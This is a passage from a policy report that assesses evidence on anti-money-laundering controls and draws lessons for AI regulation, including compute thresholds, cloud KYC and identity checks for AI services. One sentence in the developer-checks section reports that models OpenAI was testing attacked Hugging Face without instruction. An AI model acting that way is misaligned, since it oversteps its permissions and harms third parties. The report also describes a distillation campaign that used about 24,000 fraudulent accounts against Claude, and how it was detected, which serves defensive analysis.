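Most emails received no reply, so the chance of success per email was lower. About 8.4% of emails in the international sample and 9.2% in a separate US sample produced an offer of a company with no identity check. A criminal needs only one offer, and if each email has an independent 8.4% chance, someone who sends 30 has a 93% chance of getting at least one. This is a simple form of displacement, in which a customer whom one firm turns away can write to the next.

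To test whether the silent firms were screening out suspicious customers, the researchers sent those firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% of those that had never replied ignored this message too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk.

The table shows how the wording changed the results, as a percentage of all emails sent, including those that got no reply.

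| Type of email | International: no identification needed | International: certified identification needed | US: no identification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer from a low-risk country | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% |
| Cites the FATF rules | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.8% |
| Cites the rules and mentions penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | Not tested |
| Says the US tax agency enforces the rules | Not tested | Not tested | 7.6% |
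| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | Not tested |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9% | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Telling firms about the rules made no significant difference to how many offered an anonymous company, so ignorance of the rules was probably not the problem. Mentioning international penalties made no significant difference either. Mentioning the US tax agency reduced the number of offers, but mainly because fewer firms replied. Among the American firms that did reply, 38% offered an anonymous company, compared with 41% for the low-risk customer, and hardly any asked for identification in either case.

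The study's summary overstates the effect of offering extra money. It describes a precipitous fall in requests for certified documents, but the rate fell by about a quarter, from 18.9% to 14.2%. Offers to sell a company without requiring identification also fell, by an amount that could be due to chance. The money made firms less strict, but there is no sign that it made a fully anonymous company easier to buy.

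A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an anonymous company, but only about 8 in rich countries. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. Findley and colleagues note that several countries that regulate these sellers had near-perfect records, whereas many countries, including the United States, did not license them. The identity check can therefore work where a regulator enforces it, but its worldwide effect is still small if customers can buy from firms in other countries.

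### Stricter laws and the behaviour of banks

Governments tightened the rules on company ownership over the next decade. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails and compared the results with a database of AML laws in 61 jurisdictions. By 2015, even the jurisdictions with the weakest laws scored higher than most of those with the strongest laws had in 1990.

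The firms' behaviour had not improved. In the second round, 10% of emails led to an offer that required no identification, up from 8.7% in the first, and 5.6% led to a request for certified documents, down from 9.7%. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they had searched harder for firms the second time and the industry had changed. Some differences between countries matched differences in their laws. For 2010, a jurisdiction's score for its laws explained about 17% of the variation in how well its firms complied. The largest exception was the United States, where firms complied much less than the laws would suggest.

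The researchers suspect that public registers of company ownership, a popular reform, may have done little. Several governments set up these registers and require companies to name their real owners, but do not ask for proof. The British register contained an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". If a company files a false name and it is accepted, the real owner is no easier to find.

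Banks might be more careful than company sellers because they are larger and more closely supervised. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports an experiment on about 5,000 banks and branches around the world. This time the researchers registered real companies, in places with different risk levels under international guidance, including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands and Papua New Guinea. They asked each bank three times for an account. Banks answered 22.7% of the 15,563 requests.

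AML rules call for a risk-based approach, which means checking high-risk customers more thoroughly than low-risk ones. The banks hardly did so. Only the clearest warning signs, a link to Pakistan or a refusal to name the owner, led to significantly more refusals, and even then the banks that did not refuse asked for no more proof of identity than usual. Whether a company claimed $500,000 or $30 million in business also made no significant difference, which counts against the theory that banks knowingly take risks for profit. When asked to predict the results, 116 scholars expected banks to respond much more strongly to risk.

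Findley and colleagues attribute this to what they call organisational scripts. A large bank writes standard procedures so that thousands of employees will act the same way, and staff who follow them do not make fine judgements about individual customers. In their later summary, *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman conclude that the rules "don't work".

That is too broad a conclusion from this experiment. A bank that demanded a certified passport from every customer would also appear insensitive to risk, even if its checks were strict. And an email is only the first contact, so a bank may look more closely once the customer applies or money starts to move. The experiment does show that banks do not adjust their checks in the way the rules assume.

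Banks sometimes treat whole groups of real customers in the same all-or-nothing way. According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2019), banks in Britain, the United States and Australia came to see transfers to Somalia as a risk around 2012. Working out which money transfer businesses they could trust would have been expensive, so the banks closed the accounts of all those sending money to Somalia. Somali families then relied more on informal networks known as hawalas. The rules had therefore moved some lawful payments, and presumably any unlawful ones among them, into channels that are harder for the authorities to monitor.

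### How much criminal money the authorities recover

*Anti-money laundering* (2020), by the researcher Ronald Pol, gives the harshest assessment of AML rules, calculating that they have an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the figures behind this calculation. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, and businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance.

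Official estimates of the share of criminal money seized are also low. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put criminal proceeds at about 3.6% of the world economy, and estimated that authorities seized or froze perhaps 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. In 2019, 3.6% of the world economy would have been roughly Pol's $3 trillion. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. Europol's figure is higher partly because it compared confiscations with a narrower estimate, which covered only revenue from illegal markets within the EU.

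Each estimate divides the money recovered by a very uncertain guess at total criminal proceeds, but the authorities recover a very small share whether those proceeds are 2% or 5% of the world economy. Pol's $3 billion would be about 0.17% of proceeds in the first case and about 0.07% in the second.

The recovery rate leaves out any crime that AML rules deter, as well as offenders who go to prison after spending everything, so it does not by itself show that the rules achieve very little. Halliday and colleagues note that most criminals outside an elite seem to spend their proceeds quickly and launder relatively little, so much of the $3 trillion may never have passed through a bank's checks. The rate also includes some money that police recover through ordinary detective work without AML reports, which makes the rules look more effective than they are. Pol's own earlier paper, *Uncomfortable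 truths?*, describes some of the data as "poorly substantiated".

Estimates of the costs are no more reliable. A senior researcher at an international financial institution guessed, in a private conversation with Halliday and colleagues, that the whole system might have cost about $1 trillion over nearly thirty years. At Pol's figure of $300 billion a year, businesses alone would spend that much in less than four years.

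### Why the data cannot settle the question

Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, think the available data can't show whether anti-money-laundering rules have succeeded or failed. They found no credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, either worldwide or in any one country, and none for most of the specific harms the rules are meant to reduce. Without those estimates, nobody can tell whether laundering has gone up or down, or how much the rules contributed to any change.

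The stated goals of AML rules also make the rules harder to evaluate. Halliday and colleagues list aims that officials have given, from suppressing drug crime and terrorism to protecting tax revenue and financial stability. Some of these aims can conflict, as when international sanctions against a country with weak AML rules destabilise its banks. Officials have never explained how the required measures should produce the intended results, so evaluators do not know which effects to look for or when to expect them.

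Governments have made little effort to find out whether anti-money-laundering (AML) rules work. The IMF, the World Bank and national treasuries all have large research departments, but Halliday and colleagues found that none had carried out a substantial evaluation or paid for a method of doing so. International bodies instead concentrated on whether countries had passed the right laws and set up the right agencies. The system has been very successful by that standard, since almost every country has done both.

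Halliday and colleagues are still sceptical, citing repeated scandals at major banks and finding no evidence for many of the larger claims made for the rules. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also conclude that the US system "seems far from effective", though they accept that its efficacy is hard to measure. Their caution is reasonable. The tests on company sellers and banks found serious faults in particular controls, but those controls may still stop some crime.

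Long-standing estimates put money laundering at 2 to 5% of the world economy, a range too wide to rule out a substantial effect from AML rules. If the rules had cut laundering by a third, from 4.5% to 3%, both figures would fall within that range. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a book review in the IMF's magazine, therefore goes too far when it concludes that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed laundering because its scale is still broadly in line with those estimates.

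## Why anti-money-laundering rules lasted and what finally changed them

In 1972 the US Treasury told banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and the figure has never changed. In the Bank Secrecy Act, Congress had asked for reports that would be highly useful to investigators and left the Treasury to choose the threshold. GAO calculates that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had risen with prices.

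If the reporting threshold had risen with inflation, firms would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. Instead, the number they file each year has grown by about 62% since 2002. Because the threshold stayed fixed, inflation extended the rule to payments of lower real value each year, without Congress or the Treasury having to decide to cover them.

Indexing is one sensible way to set the threshold, but there are others. People now make fewer large purchases in cash, so a $10,000 cash payment may be a stronger sign of something unusual than it was in 1972. The Treasury could have tested several thresholds against what investigators use.

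### How the duty grew

While the threshold stayed the same, officials kept adding to the reporting requirements. The Treasury added the rule on combining smaller payments in 1987. In 1992 Congress authorised suspicious activity reports, which gave investigators a more targeted source of leads. According to GAO, the Treasury made few cuts to cash reporting in response.

Congress tried to reduce the number of reports. A 1994 law required the Treasury to exempt some customers, and the Treasury wrote the exemptions in 1997 and 1998. But large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom use them, because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more compliance risk than filing the report. An examiner may object if a bank wrongly exempts a supermarket, and the bank avoids that risk by reporting the supermarket every week, even if it is honest.

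The form also got longer when electronic filing became compulsory in 2013. FinCEN added optional fields, such as the customer's gender and an industry code, which law enforcement had said would help with searches. GAO later estimated that about 60% of agencies rarely or never used the gender field, and about 75% rarely or never used the industry code. Banks still filled in the gender on 77% of reports because official guidance expects them to complete an optional field if they know the answer.

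FinCEN had no performance goals for cash reports, although they make up about three-quarters of all filings under the Act. It did have a general measure of how useful agencies found its reports, but GAO considered the surveys behind that measure unreliable.

In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress ordered the Treasury to conduct three reviews and report on them by January 2022: one of its regulations as a whole, one of the reporting requirements, and one of the dollar thresholds. By July 2024, the Treasury had still not reported on the requirements or the thresholds. Officials blamed competing priorities, including other tasks the Act had given them. The Act did not raise the threshold automatically if the Treasury missed the deadline, so the delay left the old rule in place. A House bill in the 2025–26 U.S. Congress would order another review and report.

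### Defensive filing

The banks' reasoning about exemptions is an example of defensive filing, which means reporting a transaction to avoid a penalty rather than because the report is likely to be useful. The economist Előd Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built a formal model of how this can leave the authorities with more reports but less information. The argument has four steps:

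1. A bank knows more about its customers than the authorities do, but it cannot pass on everything its staff know. The authorities mainly learn that the bank chose to report a transaction.
2. The bank faces a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. A useless report costs it only the time spent writing it.
3. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that it finds less and less suspicious.
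4. The authorities cannot investigate every report or tell which ones worried the bank most, so each report tells them less.

An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. A bank has 100 transactions with a 20% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 2% chance and 10,000 with a 0.2% chance. Each report costs $100 to file, so the bank reports a transaction if the chance of laundering multiplied by the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds $100. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover the failure to report.

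| Expected fine for a missed case | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 1,100 | 40 | 3.6 |
| $100,000 | 11,100 | 60 | 0.5 |

If the authorities have enough staff to investigate 100 reports and pick them at random, they find 20 cases when the fine is lowest and probably one or none when it is highest. Takáts suggests reducing fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In this example, a $900 fee would raise the cost of a report to $1,000, so a bank facing an expected fine of $10,000 would go back to reporting only the 100 most suspicious transactions.

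The American record up to the mid-2000s fits the model. Fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports, but money-laundering prosecutions fell. Prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons, since federal investigators also turned to terrorism after 2001. In the Netherlands, banks filed fewer but better reports, perhaps because Dutch supervisors dealt with them more cooperatively than American supervisors dealt with American banks.

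Evidence from Italy points partly the other way. Using confidential data, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* that banks filed more reports after an inspection, notably when the authorities then took some kind of action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with the model, in which a higher fine leads banks to report more laundering cases (60 instead of 20 in the example) but lowers their share of all reports. Italian banks may also have been reporting too little before the inspections.

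Defensive filing mixes useful reports with irrelevant ones, which does the most damage when investigators read reports to find new cases. If they already have a suspect and search the database for a name, thousands of irrelevant reports do little harm beyond the cost of filing them. American investigators mostly search by name, so defensive filing may waste more of the banks' money than of investigators' time.

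### The pressure of international lists

Governments have their own reason to keep controls that do not work, which is to stay off two lists of countries that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) updates three times a year. The grey list names countries that have promised to correct weaknesses under FATF's monitoring. The black list names the countries FATF considers most dangerous, and it asks other governments to take special measures against them. Foreign banks may delay or refuse payments from a listed country, which hurts importers, exporters and families who depend on money from abroad.

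FATF assessors check whether a country's laws contain what FATF's 40 recommendations call for, and since 2013 they have also judged how well its system works in practice. In the round of assessments that began that year, poor marks for the laws alone were enough to put a country under review. A country that repeals a required control immediately loses marks for its laws. To avoid losing marks for effectiveness too, it would have to convince the assessors that the control had achieved nothing, and hardly any country has the data to do that.

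These lists help explain why customer checks and suspicious activity reports spread to almost every country and stayed there, but not why the American cash threshold lasted. FATF lets each country decide whether banks should report all large cash payments, so the United States could have raised the threshold without breaking the international standards.

### The changes of 2026

After decades of additions, US officials began to remove or rewrite several anti-money-laundering duties in 2026. The last column below is a judgement based mainly on the reasons officials gave.

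| Month | Change | Status in early December 2026 | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | FinCEN would judge AML programmes by their effectiveness | Proposed | The 2020 Act, cost and politics |
| July | The Federal Reserve would adopt the same approach | Proposed | Consistency between regulators |
| August | US companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN | Final, in force since 14 August | Cost and politics |
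| October | FinCEN dropped two proposed rules on cryptocurrency | Withdrawn | Politics |
| November | Banks would not have to check a company's owners again at each new account; new rules on identity numbers and immigration status | Proposed | Cost for the first part, politics for the rest |

The April proposal is the broadest. In a one-page summary, FinCEN points out that the existing rules contain no standard for effectiveness and presents the change as a move away from a purely "check-the-box" exercise. The notice, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), defines an effective programme as one that a firm has established and maintains. To establish a programme, a firm needs independent testing, continuing staff training, a compliance officer in the United States, and internal policies and controls based on an assessment of its risks. To maintain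 it, the firm must carry it out "in all material respects".

These are largely the four pillars that Congress listed in 1992. "Effective" here means that the programme is reasonably designed and that the bank carries it out, so a bank could meet the definition without anyone estimating how much laundering its programme prevents. FinCEN says it does not want "paper programs". In its example, a bank's programme is not reasonably designed if the bank's own tests show that a new type of customer is high-risk but it goes on treating those customers as low-risk. That would make banks act on what they learn, but they would still decide which risks to look for.

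In 2020, FinCEN considered a more demanding definition, asking the public whether an effective programme should also have to give the authorities highly useful information. In the 2026 version, according to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the bureau's director would consider usefulness when deciding whether to punish a bank, but it is not one of the four pillars.

Some critics think such reforms relabel old duties. Some commenters called FinCEN's 2024 draft redundant because programmes were already supposed to reflect each bank's risks. Others expected a new box-ticking exercise. FinCEN has since withdrawn that draft, but parts of the 2026 version could also be called relabelling. FinCEN describes its change to the training rule as "clarifying rather than substantive", and the new version moves ongoing customer checks under a different heading without altering what banks must do.

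Enforcement would change more. Once a bank has properly set up a programme, regulators could take serious action over how the bank runs it only for significant or systemic failures. Bank supervisors would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before most such actions. This would reduce the expected penalty for small mistakes, which is close to what Takáts recommends. The proposal does not rewrite the separate rules on when to file a report. But small mistakes can be the first sign of a systemic failure, and supervisors would have less power to act on them.

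FinCEN's stated reasons include the 2020 Act, which required regulators to direct banks' effort towards higher-risk customers, and President Trump's order to reduce the cost of federal regulation. Neither is evidence of how much crime a particular control prevents.

The Federal Reserve had not joined the other bank regulators in April, but its July proposal closes that gap, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Until every regulator changes its own version of the rule, some banks could face a new standard from FinCEN and an old one from their supervisor. In late October, the firm still described all these rules as proposed.

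The August rule is the only one of these changes that has removed a duty for good. A law that Congress passed with the 2020 Act required companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them. Reporting began in 2024, but court cases interrupted it, and in March 2025 the Treasury suspended the duty for American companies, presenting this as relief for small businesses. The August rule makes that exemption permanent. The duty was in force too briefly for anyone to have measured its effect on crime.

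Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the database for their own customer checks. They must still identify the owners of companies that open accounts, but they can no longer expect to check the answers against a federal record. It is uncertain how useful that record would have been, as with other registers of company owners. FATF expects authorities to be able to find a company's owners. A smaller country that gave up such a database might have feared being put on FATF's grey list, but the United States is a founding member and has great influence there.

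FinCEN's withdrawal of two proposed rules in October is a further sign that evidence about whether rules work was not the main reason for the changes. *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) reports that the bureau abandoned a proposal on mixers, services that pool many people's cryptocurrency and so hide where it came from. It also dropped a 2020 proposal on wallets that people control themselves. FinCEN cited the administration's deregulatory agenda. Neither rule had taken effect, so there was no record of whether it worked.

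The November proposal would remove one requirement and add others. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes its three parts. The first would make permanent an exemption, in force since February, that spares banks from collecting the same ownership details every time a company opens another account. WilmerHale considers the repeated collection of little value and very inconvenient for customers. This is the clearest case in 2026 of officials dropping a step because it adds almost no information, although the argument is based on common sense rather than measurement.

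The other two parts concern immigration. The proposal confirms that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. It would also stop them from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number when they identify a company's owner. Both parts carry out an executive order by President Trump. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, welcomed the proposal and expects it to make customer checks more effective. WilmerHale warns that Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine how banks justified the extra questions. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

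None of this has changed the $10,000 threshold. In June several members of Congress wrote to FinCEN asking for higher reporting thresholds. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), they put the cost of compliance at $59 billion a year and complained that enforcement pushes banks towards "liability mitigation". In July lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, on the same point. She replied that the thresholds "are being discussed at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was working on increases that would take account of how long a bank had known a customer. He aims to reduce the burden on community banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

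A Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the cash-reporting threshold to $30,000, as McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) explains. That is less than half of the inflation-adjusted figure, but it would still end the reports under $20,000 that appear in nearly half of the tax agency's investigations. Before the threshold is raised, the Treasury could sample those cases and check how many depended on the report.

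### What carries over to AI rules

Fixed numbers in AI law go out of date in the same way, but much faster. Prices took 51 years to rise by a factor of 7.3. Even by the slowest published estimate, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by that factor in less than two years. While inflation made the cash threshold cover more harmless payments, which mostly wastes money, better training methods let dangerous models stay below a compute threshold.

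Slow revision is therefore more dangerous in AI. FinCEN first asked for comments on an effectiveness standard in 2020, and six years later it had only issued a proposal. An AI rule that took as long to revise would outlast several generations of models. The missed reviews of January 2022 are also a warning for California, which is due to review its own definition by 1 January 2027. Officials are under little pressure to meet a deadline if the old rule continues when they miss it.

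Whether defensive filing becomes a problem depends on what companies must report. If they must report incidents, officials can read every report and telephone the company if one is unclear, because only a few companies develop frontier models. A duty to report suspicious customers would be different, because a large AI provider has millions of users and software can write reports for almost nothing. In the earlier example, if a report cost $1 instead of $100, the provider would report all 11,100 transactions even under the lowest fine.

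The small number of AI companies also makes it harder to study whether safety controls work. The Italian researchers could learn from inspections at many banks, but an AI regulator with five or ten companies would have to compare groups of customers or models within each company.

AI has no equivalent of FATF's lists. A government can repeal an AI control without making foreign banks suspicious of its whole economy, although companies that sell in the EU will still have to follow EU rules.

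AI safety requirements are new, so fewer jobs, software products and other rules depend on them, which makes them easier to change. The cash threshold has survived for 54 years, while company ownership reporting lasted little more than a year before the Treasury suspended it for American firms. But the Treasury did so without knowing whether the reporting worked, and a new government could remove a useful AI control just as quickly.

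## Customer identity checks for AI services and computing power

Governments and developers want to use know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI for two purposes. The first is to stop certain buyers, such as companies based in China, from renting enough computing power to train advanced models. The second is to limit a model's most dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, to customers the developer has vetted. The US government has worked mainly on the first and developers on the second.

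The idea of customer identity checks came from finance and similar fields. When the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities in January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already had similar requirements.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require every American company that rents out computers over the internet (a cloud provider) to find out whether each new customer is foreign. This would apply to ordinary storage and web hosting as well as AI, and to free trials. The provider would not have to check further if the customer and everyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it are American.

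A foreign customer would have to give a name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and a company would also name its owners. The provider would have to verify these identities before opening the account, log the IP addresses the customer connected from, and keep these records for at least two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of American computing power would have to run the same checks on their own customers.

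The provider would also have 15 days to report to the department any foreign customer whose purchase could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024). The report would include the estimated number of operations in the training run. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later.

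Each provider would certify its programme once a year. It would describe its verification tools, report how many foreign accounts it had not managed to verify, and attest that it had kept the programme up to date. The count would include only the accounts that the provider knew it had failed to verify. A customer with a good forged passport would count as verified, so a provider with weak checks could report fewer unverified accounts than one with strict checks.

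Two parts of the proposal would have made it easier to adapt than the banking rules. The department could have exempted a provider that ran a good programme for detecting abuse, which would have let the provider replace identity checks with something more effective. Any restriction the department placed on customers from a particular country would have lapsed after 365 days unless officials extended it. But providers might seldom have used the exemption, just as banks seldom use the one for cash reports. A provider would have had to build the detection programme first, with no guarantee of approval, and the department could have revoked the exemption at any time.

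Gibson Dunn expected a final rule within months, but none appears to have been issued. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and that March a public database of AI rules still listed the rule as proposed. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to call again on 8 December for mandatory screening, which suggests that the 2024 rule is not in force.

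### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A narrower duty has become law. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Chinese companies could therefore use advanced American chips in third-country data centres, "renting what they can't buy", in the words of Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act.

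The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under its main test, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers.

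Renting out large amounts of computing power suits KYC better than most businesses do. Few customers rent hundreds of advanced chips at once, so a data centre can spend days investigating each one, and a large training run lasts long enough for the data centre to notice something odd. But the check works only if the data centre can identify the customer's ultimate parent, and the shell-company experiment showed how easily a buyer can hide one. A customer might also split its business among unconnected data centres to stay below the threshold, as bank customers do with cash deposits, although training one model across distant sites is much harder than making several deposits.

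The rule targets data centres abroad, which leaves a gap for American cloud providers. Smith argues that screening their customers would also help with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a large one still needs powerful computers to run it. Screening would address part of the displacement problem, but not for models small enough to run on a buyer's own machines. Microsoft is itself one of the largest cloud providers and could absorb the cost of a new duty more easily than its smaller competitors.

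### Checks that developers apply by choice

OpenAI began vetting users of its strongest cybersecurity features in early 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the scheme as an "identity and trust-based framework" for getting these abilities to defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also reported that OpenAI was moving away from restricting its models and towards verifying their users.

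OpenAI then became more cautious. In July, models it was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI decided to give only a handful of partners the most advanced cyber abilities of its next model, Astra. No identity check could have prevented the July attack, since no customer was involved.

The current version of the scheme is called Daybreak. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity. Approved users can switch on a mode in which the model refuses fewer requests.

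Anthropic requires identity checks for some Claude capabilities. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that users may have to submit a government photo ID and a live selfie to Persona, an outside company. Passports, driving licences and national identity cards are acceptable, but student cards and employee badges are not. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic does not train models on them and looks at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal.

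A passport and a selfie can establish who someone is, but not what they intend to do, so a criminal with a genuine passport and no record would pass. OpenAI also asks about intended use, but applicants can lie. Neither company appears to have published how many impostors its checks stop or miss.

### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

The best public evidence on customer screening at an AI company is a case in which it failed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and collect training material for their own models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through commercial services that resell it. One reseller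 network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. Patterns across the accounts exposed them, including coordinated timing, shared payment methods and huge numbers of similar requests for the same narrow skills. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Analysis of behaviour uncovered organised resale that the sign-up checks, whatever they were, had not stopped.

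Resellers are a problem for KYC because even a perfect check of a reseller's identity does not show who is using the account. The 2024 proposal tried to address this by requiring resellers to check their own customers, but a reseller that hides its business from the provider would be unlikely to comply.

The case does not show that identity checks are useless. Anthropic does not say which checks these accounts had faced, so their holders may never have had to show a passport. It also does not say how many accounts it turned away. Its checks blocked half of the attempts if it refused another 24,000, and 90% if it refused 216,000. Even a 90% block rate could have little effect if the resellers made ten times as many attempts and still got all the accounts they wanted. A more useful measure would compare the number of exchanges the developers obtained with the number they would have obtained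 without the checks.

The case also doesn't show how well behaviour analysis works, because Anthropic's account covers only the campaigns it found, and nobody knows how many it missed. Behaviour analysis is unusually well suited to detecting this kind of misuse, since copying a model's abilities takes a huge number of requests. Identity checks are more useful against someone who needs help with a single cyberattack, because that person might get it in an afternoon, before any pattern emerges.

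Identity checks could also make bans last. If every account needed a different person's document and face, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people or convincing forgeries. If each borrowed identity cost $20, a made-up figure, the network would need $400,000 worth of them. A company that trains large AI models could afford that, though a petty criminal could not.

Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that the fraudulent accounts had exploited most. In October members of both parties in Congress proposed federal guidance on this kind of copying, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

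### The comparison with DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have screened customers for much longer than AI developers have. A researcher sends a genetic sequence and receives the physical DNA by post. Because some sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, many companies check both the order and the customer. The larger ones formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure.

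To join the consortium, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but the consortium did not test it again. Membership therefore did not show that a company still screened its orders. An outside test later found that most providers filled orders they should have questioned.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Homeland Security to develop a stress test for DNA screening and report the results every year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan called for the government to enforce screening by companies that supply federally funded researchers, rather than rely on voluntary attestation. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and several suppliers of screening software published a stress test of that software. They found gaps, and the software performed much better after the software suppliers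 updated it. Re-tests should work this way, but this one covered only the screening of orders, not whether companies could spot a customer with a false identity.

AI providers can monitor what a customer does after the sale and withdraw access within seconds, whereas a DNA synthesis company cannot take back an order it has shipped. So if someone is monitoring customers, a mistake in the identity check at sign-up matters less for AI services.

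### If identity checks became a general duty

A law that required identity checks for all AI services would probably produce the first signs of lock-in within a few years. Regulators would publish the number of verified customers as a measure of success. Providers would report customers they barely suspected, and would keep checking passports the same way after testers had shown that forgeries passed. Verification companies would lobby against any alternative. Other agencies would copy the requirement into their own rules, as has begun to happen with chips. According to Miller & Chevalier, a US rule of January 2025 on chip manufacturing introduced a "Know Your Customer" vetting form.

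Much of the burden would fall on honest users. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents but good reasons not to hand them over. A dissident, for example, may fear that the file will leak. Anthropic says that users can fix most failed checks by retaking the photograph in better light or using another document, which is no help to someone who has only one document or none. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company cannot make exceptions. Users can go elsewhere if one provider has such a policy, but they may lose access altogether if the law imposes it on every provider, as Somali families lost their bank transfers.

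The case for a check depends heavily on how many people have to pass it. The table compares two invented schemes over a year.

| | Every user | Only applicants for restricted abilities |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Cost of the checks | $10 million ($1 each) | $0.5 million ($50 each) |
| Honest people wrongly refused (1%) | 100,000 | 100 |
| Loss to those people | $20 million ($200 each) | $0.5 million ($5,000 each) |
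| Total cost | $30 million | $1 million |

If an average attack does $1 million of damage, the general check must prevent 30 attacks a year to justify its cost, and the narrow check only one. The narrow check can be fifty times as thorough per person and still cost far less in total. Neither check has prevented an attack if the attacker switches to an open-weight model and succeeds. This reduces the benefit of the general check more, because most of what it guards is available elsewhere.

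Legislators could decide in advance what result would justify keeping the duty to check identities. Nearly all providers should turn away testers who use false identities, since an attacker needs only one careless provider. The check should also prevent enough harm, beyond what providers already prevent by analysing behaviour, to justify its cost. A narrow check on access to dangerous abilities, or on customers who rent hundreds of advanced chips, has a reasonable chance of meeting that standard, but a passport check for everyone who uses a chatbot probably does not.

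## Model cards, transparency reports and published safety frameworks

A published document reduces harm only if somebody reads it and acts differently as a result, whereas an identity check can block an attacker directly. California, New York and the EU have nevertheless centred their rules for advanced AI on documents.

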